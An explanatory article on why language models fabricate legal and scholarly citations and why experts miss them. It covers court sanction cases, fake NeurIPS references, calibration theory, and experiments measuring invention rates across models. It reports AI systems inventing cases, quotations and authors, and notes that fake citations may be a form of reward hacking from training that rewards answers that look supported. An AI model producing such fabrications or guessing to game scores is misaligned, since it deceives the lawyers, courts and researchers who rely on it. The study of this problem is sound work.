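# Fabricated citations and technical details that look right to experts

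## Fabricated references and the people who check them

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, research paper or report that does not exist. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fabricated citations, false quotations and false technical details when people ask for legal briefs or scholarly text. Researchers usually call all of these hallucinations. These errors follow the conventions of the field so closely that trained people have accepted them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The detection company GPTZero found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading conferences on artificial intelligence.

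*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reprints one of those 100. It is titled "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks" and lists Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang as authors. Bommasani and Hendrycks, at least, are well-known AI researchers. Few-shot learning means getting a model to do a task from a handful of examples, and EFL is a real method for it. *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) introduced EFL in April 2021, though that Wang is Sinong, not Alex. The year given in the reference, 2021, therefore fits. The identifier from arXiv, the public server where AI researchers post their papers, also fits, because its first four digits, 2107, stand for July 2021.

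The number in the fabricated reference leads to a real paper. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods of prompting language models, and none of its six authors appears in the reference. Ansari describes the papers that such numbers lead to as unrelated to the references that contain them, but a hurried reader who clicked on this one would have found a paper fairly close in subject, since its abstract mentions few-shot learning. The cited paper does not exist, although almost every part of the reference corresponds to something real.

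### What a citation contains

American lawyers cite cases in a fixed format. The *Indigo Book* (Romig, 2022), a free guide to that format, uses a 1999 case about a Pepsi advertisement as an example. The parts of the citation are as follows (a reporter is a published series of court opinions).

| Part | In the example | What a reader can look up with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case name | Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc. | The parties, in a court's records or a legal database |
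| Reporter volume and first page | 88 F. Supp. 2d 116 | The opinion itself, in volume 88 of the Federal Supplement, second series, at page 116 |
| Pincite | 127 | The exact page that holds the cited passage |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | The court that decided the case, here the federal trial court for southern New York |
| Year | 1999 | The date of the decision, and whether later cases have overtaken it |

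The court and year also indicate how much weight a case carries, according to the Claremont Colleges Library's guide to legal citation. Some decisions never appear in a printed reporter, so lawyers often cite them by their number in Westlaw, a subscription database. A reader without a subscription may struggle to look them up.

An academic reference includes the authors, title, venue (the journal or conference), year and often a DOI or an arXiv number. A DOI is a permanent number, registered by the publisher, that links to the article's page. A reader can search for the authors and title in a database such as Google Scholar, or check whether the paper is in the venue's table of contents for that year.

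Much of the information in a citation is redundant. Volume and page are enough to find a case, and a DOI is enough to find an article. This redundancy makes many fabrications easy to expose once somebody checks, because all the parts of a real citation lead to the same document. In 2023 Judge Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca*, sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Castel found that its reporter citation belonged to a decision of a different court and its docket number to yet another case. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

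### Kinds of fabrication

The kinds below run roughly from the easiest to catch to the hardest, for a reader who actually tries.

A search for a wholly invented citation finds no match. In a Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a decision that does not exist. One search should raise suspicion here, but proving that something does not exist takes longer than finding something that does. A reference that an automated search fails to match may just contain a misprint or cite a paper that the database never indexed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, shows how much work it takes to confirm a fabrication. The audit started one part of its search from 904 candidate references and looked up each title in the database Semantic Scholar. A second reviewer then went through publisher pages, DOI searches and the open web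 for whatever remained.

A partly corrupted reference mixes true and false details about a real work. One NeurIPS paper cited MuSR, a real test of reasoning in language models, but left out two of its authors, added someone who had not worked on it and gave the wrong conference. Researchers disagree about when such errors make a reference fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference-checking tools, treats leaving out a real author as a hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* does not, as long as the other details are correct and a reader can identify the work. Two audits of the same papers could therefore report quite different totals.

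A borrowed identifier is a working number that leads to a different work, as in the EFL reference. These also appear in court filings. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York decision dated one day later. To catch this, a reader has to look up the number and compare the work it leads to with the one cited.

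A false quotation attributes words to a real source that does not contain them, and every part of the citation may be correct. A plaintiff in Colorado, for example, attributed a sentence about the power of courts to police themselves to the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, but the sentence does not appear in the opinion. Readers will find this out only if they search the opinion for it.

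A misrepresented source takes even more work to check, because the reader has to understand the document. In a defamation case, a lawyer cited the Pennsylvania decision *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly which words were defamatory and who said them. The case exists but contains no such ruling.

A false technical detail is made up but fits the conventions of its field. It might be an anatomical term, a function name or a measurement. It often comes without a citation, so the reader has no source to check. For example, the fake Eleventh Circuit opinion in Varghese names three judges, one of whom, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth Circuit. Federal judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts, so even a specialist would have had little reason to question the name.

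This ordering is partly a judgment call. The best evidence for it comes from an automated checker that Liu and colleagues at Princeton built on the model GPT-5. The checker reliably detected non-existent cases and mismatched names. It caught 82.6% of altered quotations and 84.0% of misrepresented holdings, but only 18.2% of wrong pincites, in part because page numbers are hard to get without a commercial database. Human readers may find different kinds of error hard to catch. The kinds also overlap. Ansari, who coded all 100 NeurIPS references, assigned every one a secondary kind as well as a main one.

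### Who is supposed to check

The lawyer who signs a court filing has the clearest duty to check its citations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing. Courts take this to mean that lawyers must read the cases they cite. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that when the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers in March 2026, it applied that duty to every citation, whether or not AI had produced it.

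Checking is looser in practice. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Judge Kearney (2026) traced a motion with faulty citations through everyone who handled it. A newly hired law clerk did the research with AI tools. The lead lawyer, in New York, asked the clerk to double-check the citations but did not check them herself. The local lawyer, in Pennsylvania, had sworn to take responsibility for the filings but signed without reading the cases. The opposing side noticed one false quotation. The judge's staff found eight citations that misstated a case, misquoted it or came from the wrong jurisdiction.

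Each person in that chain could assume that somebody earlier had done the work. The same thing happened in *Mata*. The lawyer who signed the document had not written it, and he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years. He read none of the cases. Castel quotes him as saying "I was basically looking for a flow", and he also looked for large grammatical errors.

Opponents have a motive to find bad citations, but their duty to do so is less settled. They can often answer the other side's argument without opening every case. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citations only if they "seemed off or questionable" or supported a point that wasn't routine. Judges have started to ask for more.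 In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to award legal fees to the opponents, who had not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them, as WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin law blog, reported. Wilkinson doubts that courts should sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate.

Judges and their clerks are the last to check citations. Their job is to decide the dispute, and they depend on the two sides to test each other's authorities. A Minnesota court complained in November 2025 that it should not be the "last line of defense" against fictional cases. Courts sometimes miss them too. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter, the other side's lawyer copied them into a proposed order, and the trial court adopted the order.

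Academic publishing has no equivalent of Rule 11. Authors are responsible for their reference lists, but co-authors often divide up a paper and may never look at each other's references. Reviewers judge whether the work is sound, original, significant and clear. In a year when NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions, three to five reviewers read each paper. Editors choose the reviewers and weigh their reports. A client who commissions a consultant's report wants to know whether it answers the question, and may have hired the consultant because nobody in-house knows the literature. People in all these roles judge the argument and mostly accept the references along with it.

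### Two explanations

Checking a reference can mean either a plausibility reading or a source check. A plausibility reading means judging whether the reference looks right without consulting anything outside the text. A source check means looking up the cited item and comparing it with what the text says about it.

Checking only whether a citation looks plausible is a weak way to catch fabrications. A federal judge in the District of Arizona, dealing with a brief full of bad citations, took a list of the signs of an AI-invented case from an earlier decision. The signs were a case name that appears to be real and an actual court and date, all of which a genuine citation also has.

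People also stop partway through a source check, for example after clicking a link to see that it works. The lawyer who wrote the *Mata* filing went a little further. He searched for the full text of Varghese and couldn't find it, but he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, so he cited or resubmitted the case anyway (it's unclear from his testimony which filing the search preceded). "I just never thought it could be made up", he told the court.

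One explanation for why fabrications get past experts is that they read the reference, recognise the names and vocabulary, and conclude that it is genuine. Ansari argues for a version of this, in which reviewers ask themselves whether the title suits the field, whether the link works and whether they know the authors, and a well-made fabrication passes all three tests. The special master in *Lacey v. State Farm*, who found a brief's invented authorities persuasive until he looked them up, seems to fit this explanation. The rival explanation is that experts never read the references, in which case a much worse forgery would have worked equally well.

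If experts look at references and are deceived, they should catch crude fabrications more often than polished ones, and asking them to look harder should help only a little unless they also consult the source. If they don't look, the quality of a fabrication should make no difference, and simply telling them to read the references should be enough for them to catch the crude ones.

Two of the 100 NeurIPS references are very crude. One gives its author as "Firstname Lastname" and promises an arXiv number later. No attentive reader would accept that, so probably nobody looked at the references in those papers, or at least nobody who looked said anything. It is much harder to draw a conclusion from the other 98. Most are plausible, but language models mostly produce plausible references, and the sample contains only fabrications that survived review. Nobody knows how many the reviewers caught,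 or whether those were cruder. Ansari did not test his account of reviewers' shortcuts on any reviewers. Errors in reference lists were common long before language models, which also suggests that people don't look, although old misprints and new inventions may escape notice for different reasons.

The explanations can also be true together. Wilkinson's lawyers looked up only the citations that seemed off, and readers who do this never check a fabrication that looks convincing. Telling this apart from simple neglect would take an experiment that varies both how crude the fabrication is and whether readers have been asked to examine the references. Unprompted readers are looking at the references if they catch the crude fabrications but pass the polished ones, and neglecting them if they pass both.

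## Why a language model's inventions look typical, in theory

The mix of real and invented details in the EFL reference is about what one would expect from how language models write and what they can learn in training.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reference is the product of the steps:

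P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token, and the bar means "given". Unless the model has a search tool, no step checks whether the finished reference exists.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the researchers had a model recommend references in a format that left no room for "I don't know". The model produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", by Ian Goodfellow and six co-authors, in *Communications of the ACM*, 2023, volume 66, issue 2, pages 84–96. All seven did write a paper for that journal, but it is called "Generative adversarial networks" and appeared in 2020, in volume 63, issue 11, pages 139–144.

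Each piece of the invention is a reasonable guess given the pieces before it. After "Goodfellow, I." the other six names are easy to predict, because many reference lists print them in that order. "Generative Adversarial" is the obvious start for a title by these people, and their original 2014 conference paper did use "Nets". The subtitle matches that of a well-known 2013 survey that Yoshua Bengio, the last of the seven, co-wrote on another subject. The model got the year wrong but gave a volume number that fits it, since volume 66 belongs to 2023 if volume 63 belongs to 2020.

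What a language model has and hasn't learned has to explain why its inventions look typical. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token, and the reverse. So, leaving aside limits on computing power, writing one token at a time adds no errors of its own.

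### Form before facts

Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million references, and 20 of them cite one obscure paper. All 100 million show what a reference looks like. Many thousands show which journals publish work in the paper's field and how those journals number their volumes. Only 20 show the obscure paper's title, authors and pages.

*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) tested BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT recalled almost none of the isolated facts that appeared fewer than 15 times in training, and about 80% of those that appeared 100 times. But when facts followed a general pattern, it learned them perfectly from a single appearance each. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) found near-verbatim recall of references only for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations.

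The order of learning is clearest in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), in which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on made-up biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Very early on, the models learned how common each value was overall, and they predicted attributes as well as an ideal model with no information about any individual. Their performance then stalled for a time almost proportional to the number of people. They learned which attributes belonged to which person only after that.

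During that stall, a model could write a fluent biography that named a university from the right list, but it would nearly always be the wrong one. As soon as the models learned about individuals, they also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people who had never appeared in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those they had seen, but a reader can't see that difference in the finished text.

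The biographies are artificial and the models tiny by current standards, so the exact timings probably don't carry over, but the general order seems more likely to. A large model has learned the form of references thoroughly, and for rarely cited works it fills in typical details.

### Calibration and facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala prove that predicting text well leads a language model to invent some facts. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn its rules.

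The theorem depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each appear, on average, in one in a million real documents, and if the same holds at every other level of probability. A calibrated model can still generate many false statements. For example, a group of 1,000 statements, each with a probability of one in a million, meets the condition if one is true and appears in one in a thousand documents, while the other 999 are false and never appear.

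The other ingredient is the missing mass, the chance that the next document from the same source contains a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that it can be estimated by the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 training documents each contain a fact found in no other document, the next document has about a 20% chance of containing a new one.

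The argument then runs as follows. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as they really have, here at least roughly 20%. Since the facts are arbitrary, nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones. Plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber truths (there are far more possible citations than real ones), so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 1 − δ,

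H ≥ M − C − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

H is the rate at which the model generates false statements. M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, and C is the model's miscalibration, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The number of training documents is n, and s measures how rare true statements are, with at least eˢ falsehoods for every fact. For large training sets and citation-like facts, the last two terms are tiny, so the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once, minus its miscalibration.

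Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this on film records, which resemble references in structure (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year). They used a bigram model, which chooses each field based only on the one before. As the share of records that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented records rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of invented records stayed below 100% because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. Every neighbouring pair of fields in a record invented by such a model also occurs in the training data, so someone who checked the record pair by pair would find nothing wrong.

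### Do references fit the theorem?

Kalai and Vempala doubt that their bound explains fabricated references. Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few papers would therefore appear only once in the training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeat the point in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and suggest that models may instead store facts about papers badly.

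A language model's storage is limited. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured a capacity of about two bits of knowledge per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured 3.6 bits per parameter with a different method. According to an estimate cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. References share that space with everything else a model learns. Learning a pattern uses the space better than memorising an obscure title, because the pattern improves the prediction of millions of references and the title improves very few.

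The theorem may fit some legal material better. An unpublished order from a trial court might appear on only one or two public pages, and few documents record which page of an opinion contains a given sentence. This is guesswork, though, because the leading AI companies don't publish their training data.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The theorem applies to models that have only been through pretraining, where they learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to be helpful and accurate, which could include training them to admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests discourage such admissions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores better on average by guessing, even when asked for a stranger's birthday, where a guess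 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for declining to answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
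| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

On accuracy alone o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% confident.

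In a 2026 paper, researchers tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered each question twice and declined if its answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 71% to 61%, while its wrong answers, going by the published scores, fell from about 28% to 9%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, though the experiment doesn't show that any developer has done so. SimpleQA doesn't test reference lists, but the same incentive probably applies to them, since a user who asks for ten references may prefer a model that supplies ten to one that supplies six and declines to give the rest.

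### Abstention, search and more data

Kalai and Vempala don't think hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title, and neither do Kalai's later co-authors. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything. It isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Further training also tends to reduce calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4, so the bound is weaker for the chatbots that lawyers and researchers use.

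Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show under similar assumptions that any model which gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. This is a severe restriction for references, because a model that stayed within its training data could cite only works it had memorised. Abstaining makes a model less useful, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes a choice between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers over a wide range of questions.

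*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) presents the more optimistic argument that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone needs. The proof shows that such a combination exists, but not that anyone could assemble it in practice.

The most practical objection is that a model with search can look up a paper and copy the reference instead of reconstructing it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that retrieving documents makes accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training. Kalai and colleagues reply that scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. A model can also find a real paper and misreport its contents. Search should therefore reduce wholly invented references more than it reduces false quotations and misrepresented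 sources.

### The reader as a statistical test

Kalai and colleagues also consider the task of sorting statements as valid or wrong using a model's own probabilities, when half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate at this task, minus small corrections. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because these are easy to tell from correct spellings, but they still get birthdays wrong because birthdays follow no pattern that would help with the sorting.

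A reader who judges a citation or technical detail by whether it looks plausible is doing the same task of sorting real from invented. The reader looks for breaks in the pattern, but training has already removed most of the errors that would show up that way.

Some made-up numbers show how little such a reading can achieve. Suppose that 1% of references are fake, and that plausibility reading passes 95% of real references and 90% of fakes. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reference which has passed is fake:

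(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0095, or about 0.95%

Reading the reference has hardly changed the chance that it is fake from 1%. Suppose the reader instead checks the source, and that 98% of real references pass (the rest have misprints or are missing from the database), as do 2% of fakes. If a reference passes, the chance that it is fake falls to about 0.02%. For 10,000 references, of which 100 are fake, the results are as follows.

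| | No reading | Plausibility reading | Source check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real references passed | 9,900 | 9,405 | 9,702 |
| Fakes passed | 100 | 90 | 2 |
| Fakes as a share of those passed | 1% | 0.95% | 0.02% |
| Real references flagged | 0 | 495 | 198 |
| Fakes flagged | 0 | 10 | 98 |

The first two columns are almost the same. An expert who reads every reference but judges each one by how it looks lets through 90 fakes, and one who skips the reference list lets through 100. The theory therefore makes it believable that fakes deceive careful experts, but it can't show that the experts read the references, and counting the fakes that survive review would barely help tell the two explanations apart.

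The table also applies to the lawyers who look up only the references that seem off. They would check 505 references and find about 10 of the 100 fakes, compared with about five if they picked 505 at random.

The gap between the two pass rates depends on how closely the inventions match real references. If fakes had exactly the same mix of names, venues and title patterns as real references, any test that used only those features would pass both equally often, and passing would be no evidence that a reference was real. Fakes could even pass more often than real references, because real titles are sometimes odd and models tend to produce likely words. If fakes passed 97% of the time, the chance that a reference that passed was fake would rise slightly, to 1.02%.

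The calculation leaves out what experts remember. Someone who knew all of Dan Hendrycks's papers could have rejected the EFL reference immediately. But even a reader who rejected half of all fakes would only lower the chance from 1% to 0.53%. Measuring real pass rates requires experiments on readers.

The base rate is also an assumption, and it would be much higher in a brief whose author admits using a chatbot. If 20% of the references were fake, reading for plausibility would leave 19% fake, and checking the sources would leave about 0.5%.

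### Three readers

NeurIPS assigns at least three reviewers to each paper, and as many lawyers may read a court filing. If three readers judge independently and each passes 90% of fakes, 73% of fakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get past all three. Together, the readers also wrongly flag more real references than one reader would, so a reference that passes all three still has a 0.85% chance of being fake.

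Independence here means that knowing one reader's verdict on a fake doesn't help you predict another's. Readers with the same training probably don't judge independently. If all three have the same expectations, they pass the same fakes, and up to 90% get past the whole group. In the best case, each reader catches a different 10%, perhaps because they know different literatures, and 70% of fakes still get through.

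Three source checks would let through only eight fakes in a million if they were independent, but they too could fail together. If every reader stops after seeing that the link works, a fake citation that uses a real paper's identifier gets past all three.

Fakes also tend to come in groups, which should help the reader. If each of five fakes in a document has an independent 90% chance of getting past a reader, the reader would miss all five only 59% of the time, and finding one is a good reason to check the rest. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California appeal, the opening brief contained 21 fabricated quotations. The opposing lawyers missed all 21, which would happen about 11% of the time on the same assumptions. Perhaps false quotations get past readers far more than 90% of the time, or perhaps the lawyers didn't read them closely. One case can't settle it, especially one that became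 well known partly because the lawyers missed all the fakes.

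## Experiments on how often models invent references and what the inventions look like

If models learn the form of references well before they learn the details of obscure papers, they should invent references most often when people ask about recent or rarely cited work. Researchers have tested this by asking models for references and looking them up. They report invention rates from zero to 98%, depending on the model, the request and what they count as an invention.

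### Lists on demand

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *GHOSTCITE*, testing 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. Each prompt named one of 40 computer science fields and a representative paper, and required exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references, which had to be "realistic and credible". The models produced about 332,000 usable references. The researchers searched for each title in the computer science index DBLP, in Google Scholar and on the open web, and counted a reference as invented if they found no title at least 90% similar.

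By that measure, 50.3% of the references were fake. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, at 14.2%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B did worst, at 94.9%. Among better-known models, the rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the failures by hand and confirmed 392, so false alarms explain little of the overall rate. The prompt may explain more, because it forbade the models to return a short list, which few people who use a chatbot for research do. The researchers treat their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of everyday use.

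The pattern across years and fields fits the theory. The share of fake references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. Part of that rise is inevitable, because a model's training data can't include papers published after the data was collected. Rates ranged from 29% in computation and language, the field that studies language models, to 80% in digital libraries, though some of the gap between fields may come from the choice of representative papers. Grok 4 Fast invented all of its references in artificial intelligence, mostly by combining pieces of the examples in the prompt.

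The measured rate of invented references depends heavily on how researchers count them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models from 2024 to early 2026, in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser scored each reference against its best match in three databases, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Anything below 80 counted as a hallucination, which gave rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. But when Naser had a model with web search check a sample, it classified 71 of the 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 as real. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the overall rate from 42% to 17%.

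| Model | Fake if the line is 80 | Fake if the line is 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser cutoff is probably closer to the share of works that don't exist, while the stricter one also includes many partly corrupted references. Model rankings also don't carry over well between experiments. DeepSeek-V3.1 invented about 14% of its references both under Naser's looser cutoff and in the test by Xu and colleagues, but Llama 4 Maverick invented 12% in the first and 46% in the second.

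All ten models Naser tested did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. By the strict criterion, the rates were 74% and 55%. Both are above the average for the whole audit, presumably because it also included another kind of prompt. Structural engineering had the highest rate of the four fields, and AI the lowest. Naser also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues, who found that 6% of GPT-4o's references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28% or more for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

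When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers included any. Asking for references seems to prompt models to invent them, and lawyers and researchers have good reason to ask.

### One missing reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to actual writing in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and the researchers ran them without web search in April and July 2026. Any real paper counted as a success, even if it didn't suit the passage.

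Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched nothing in four bibliographic databases. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026 and 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined, invented 13.0%. Declining prevented some inventions, but it didn't make the remaining answers especially reliable.

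The details were often wrong even when the model had found a real paper. Among references with a real title and a working identifier for the same paper, the journal was right in 97% and the year in 96%, but the author list was right in only 52%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had made up the others, so a reader who recognised the title and first author would have little reason to suspect the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often (78% and 77% of the time), but Opus got the authors right for 79% of those papers and Sonnet for 29%. Overall, 14.9% of responses were correct in every field that Topaz and colleagues checked. Among responses from the 2026 models, 31.8% were.

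### Legal documents

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They started from real court filings that contained hallucinated citations, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. One prompt describes a litigant who can't afford the court's fees and asks for a formal objection, with relevant cases, to a recommendation that she pay them.

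The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as a hallucination if no such case existed or if the reporter citation belonged to a case with a different name. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" uses the volume and page of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They didn't count false quotations or misrepresented cases, so the true error rates are higher.

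The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Newer models also cited more cases per document, which adds to the work of checking them. If hallucinations were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 22% chance of containing at least one at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

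The cases became less famous. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 citations each, while the median for GPT-4o went as low as 105. A lawyer is less likely to know such cases from memory. Obscure cases should also be the hardest for a model to recall, but GPT-4o had the lowest error rate despite citing the most obscure ones, so obscurity can't fully explain the later rise. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that training on people's preferences may also be a cause, because it rewards answers that look supported, and a fake citation makes an answer look as well supported as a real one does to anyone who doesn't check.

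Models also make up what real court cases decided. In a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, four models were given a case's citation and year and asked for its main holding. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if the model's two attempts disagreed. Liu and colleagues checked 300 of these answers in Westlaw, favouring consistent ones in their selection. The study had judged 115 of them consistent, but only 42 of the 300 were right, so in at least 73 cases a model had given compatible answers twice and been wrong. These were older models, but the result is a reason to be wary of any safeguard that relies on asking a model the same question again.

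### Models that can search

Most of these tests did not give models web access, though most researchers now use models with it. Xu and colleagues turned on web search and step-by-step reasoning for half of their prompts. The average rate of fake references barely changed, from 52.7% to 54.8%, while GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. However, they controlled these settings through an outside service that gives access to many companies' models, so the result may be weak evidence about the search tools in the companies' own products.

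Two other experiments suggest that search nearly eliminates wholly invented references but leaves many smaller errors. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that mid-2025 models suggested for literature reviews. Only 3% were fabricated, but 64% had at least one wrong detail. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web at length before it answers, fabricated none, and 78% of its references were perfect.

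In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They asked for each paper's BibTeX entry, the structured data many scientists use to build their reference lists. Each model had its maker's search tool, and the models ran a search for 97% of the entries. Of the individual fields, 83.6% were correct and 1.8% were fabrications with no traceable source. But an entry has up to nine fields, and only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. The most common error was a missing field.

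| Field | Popular papers | Rarely cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author's surname | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Title | 91% | 74% | 72% |
| Year | 99% | 88% | 67% |
| DOI | 90% | 73% | 52% |
| Page numbers | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| All fields | 93% | 82% | 65% |

The models already had the title and first author, so even these figures overstate how well the models can look things up. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83% of fields right, against 57% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude, so the quality of the search tool probably matters a good deal too.

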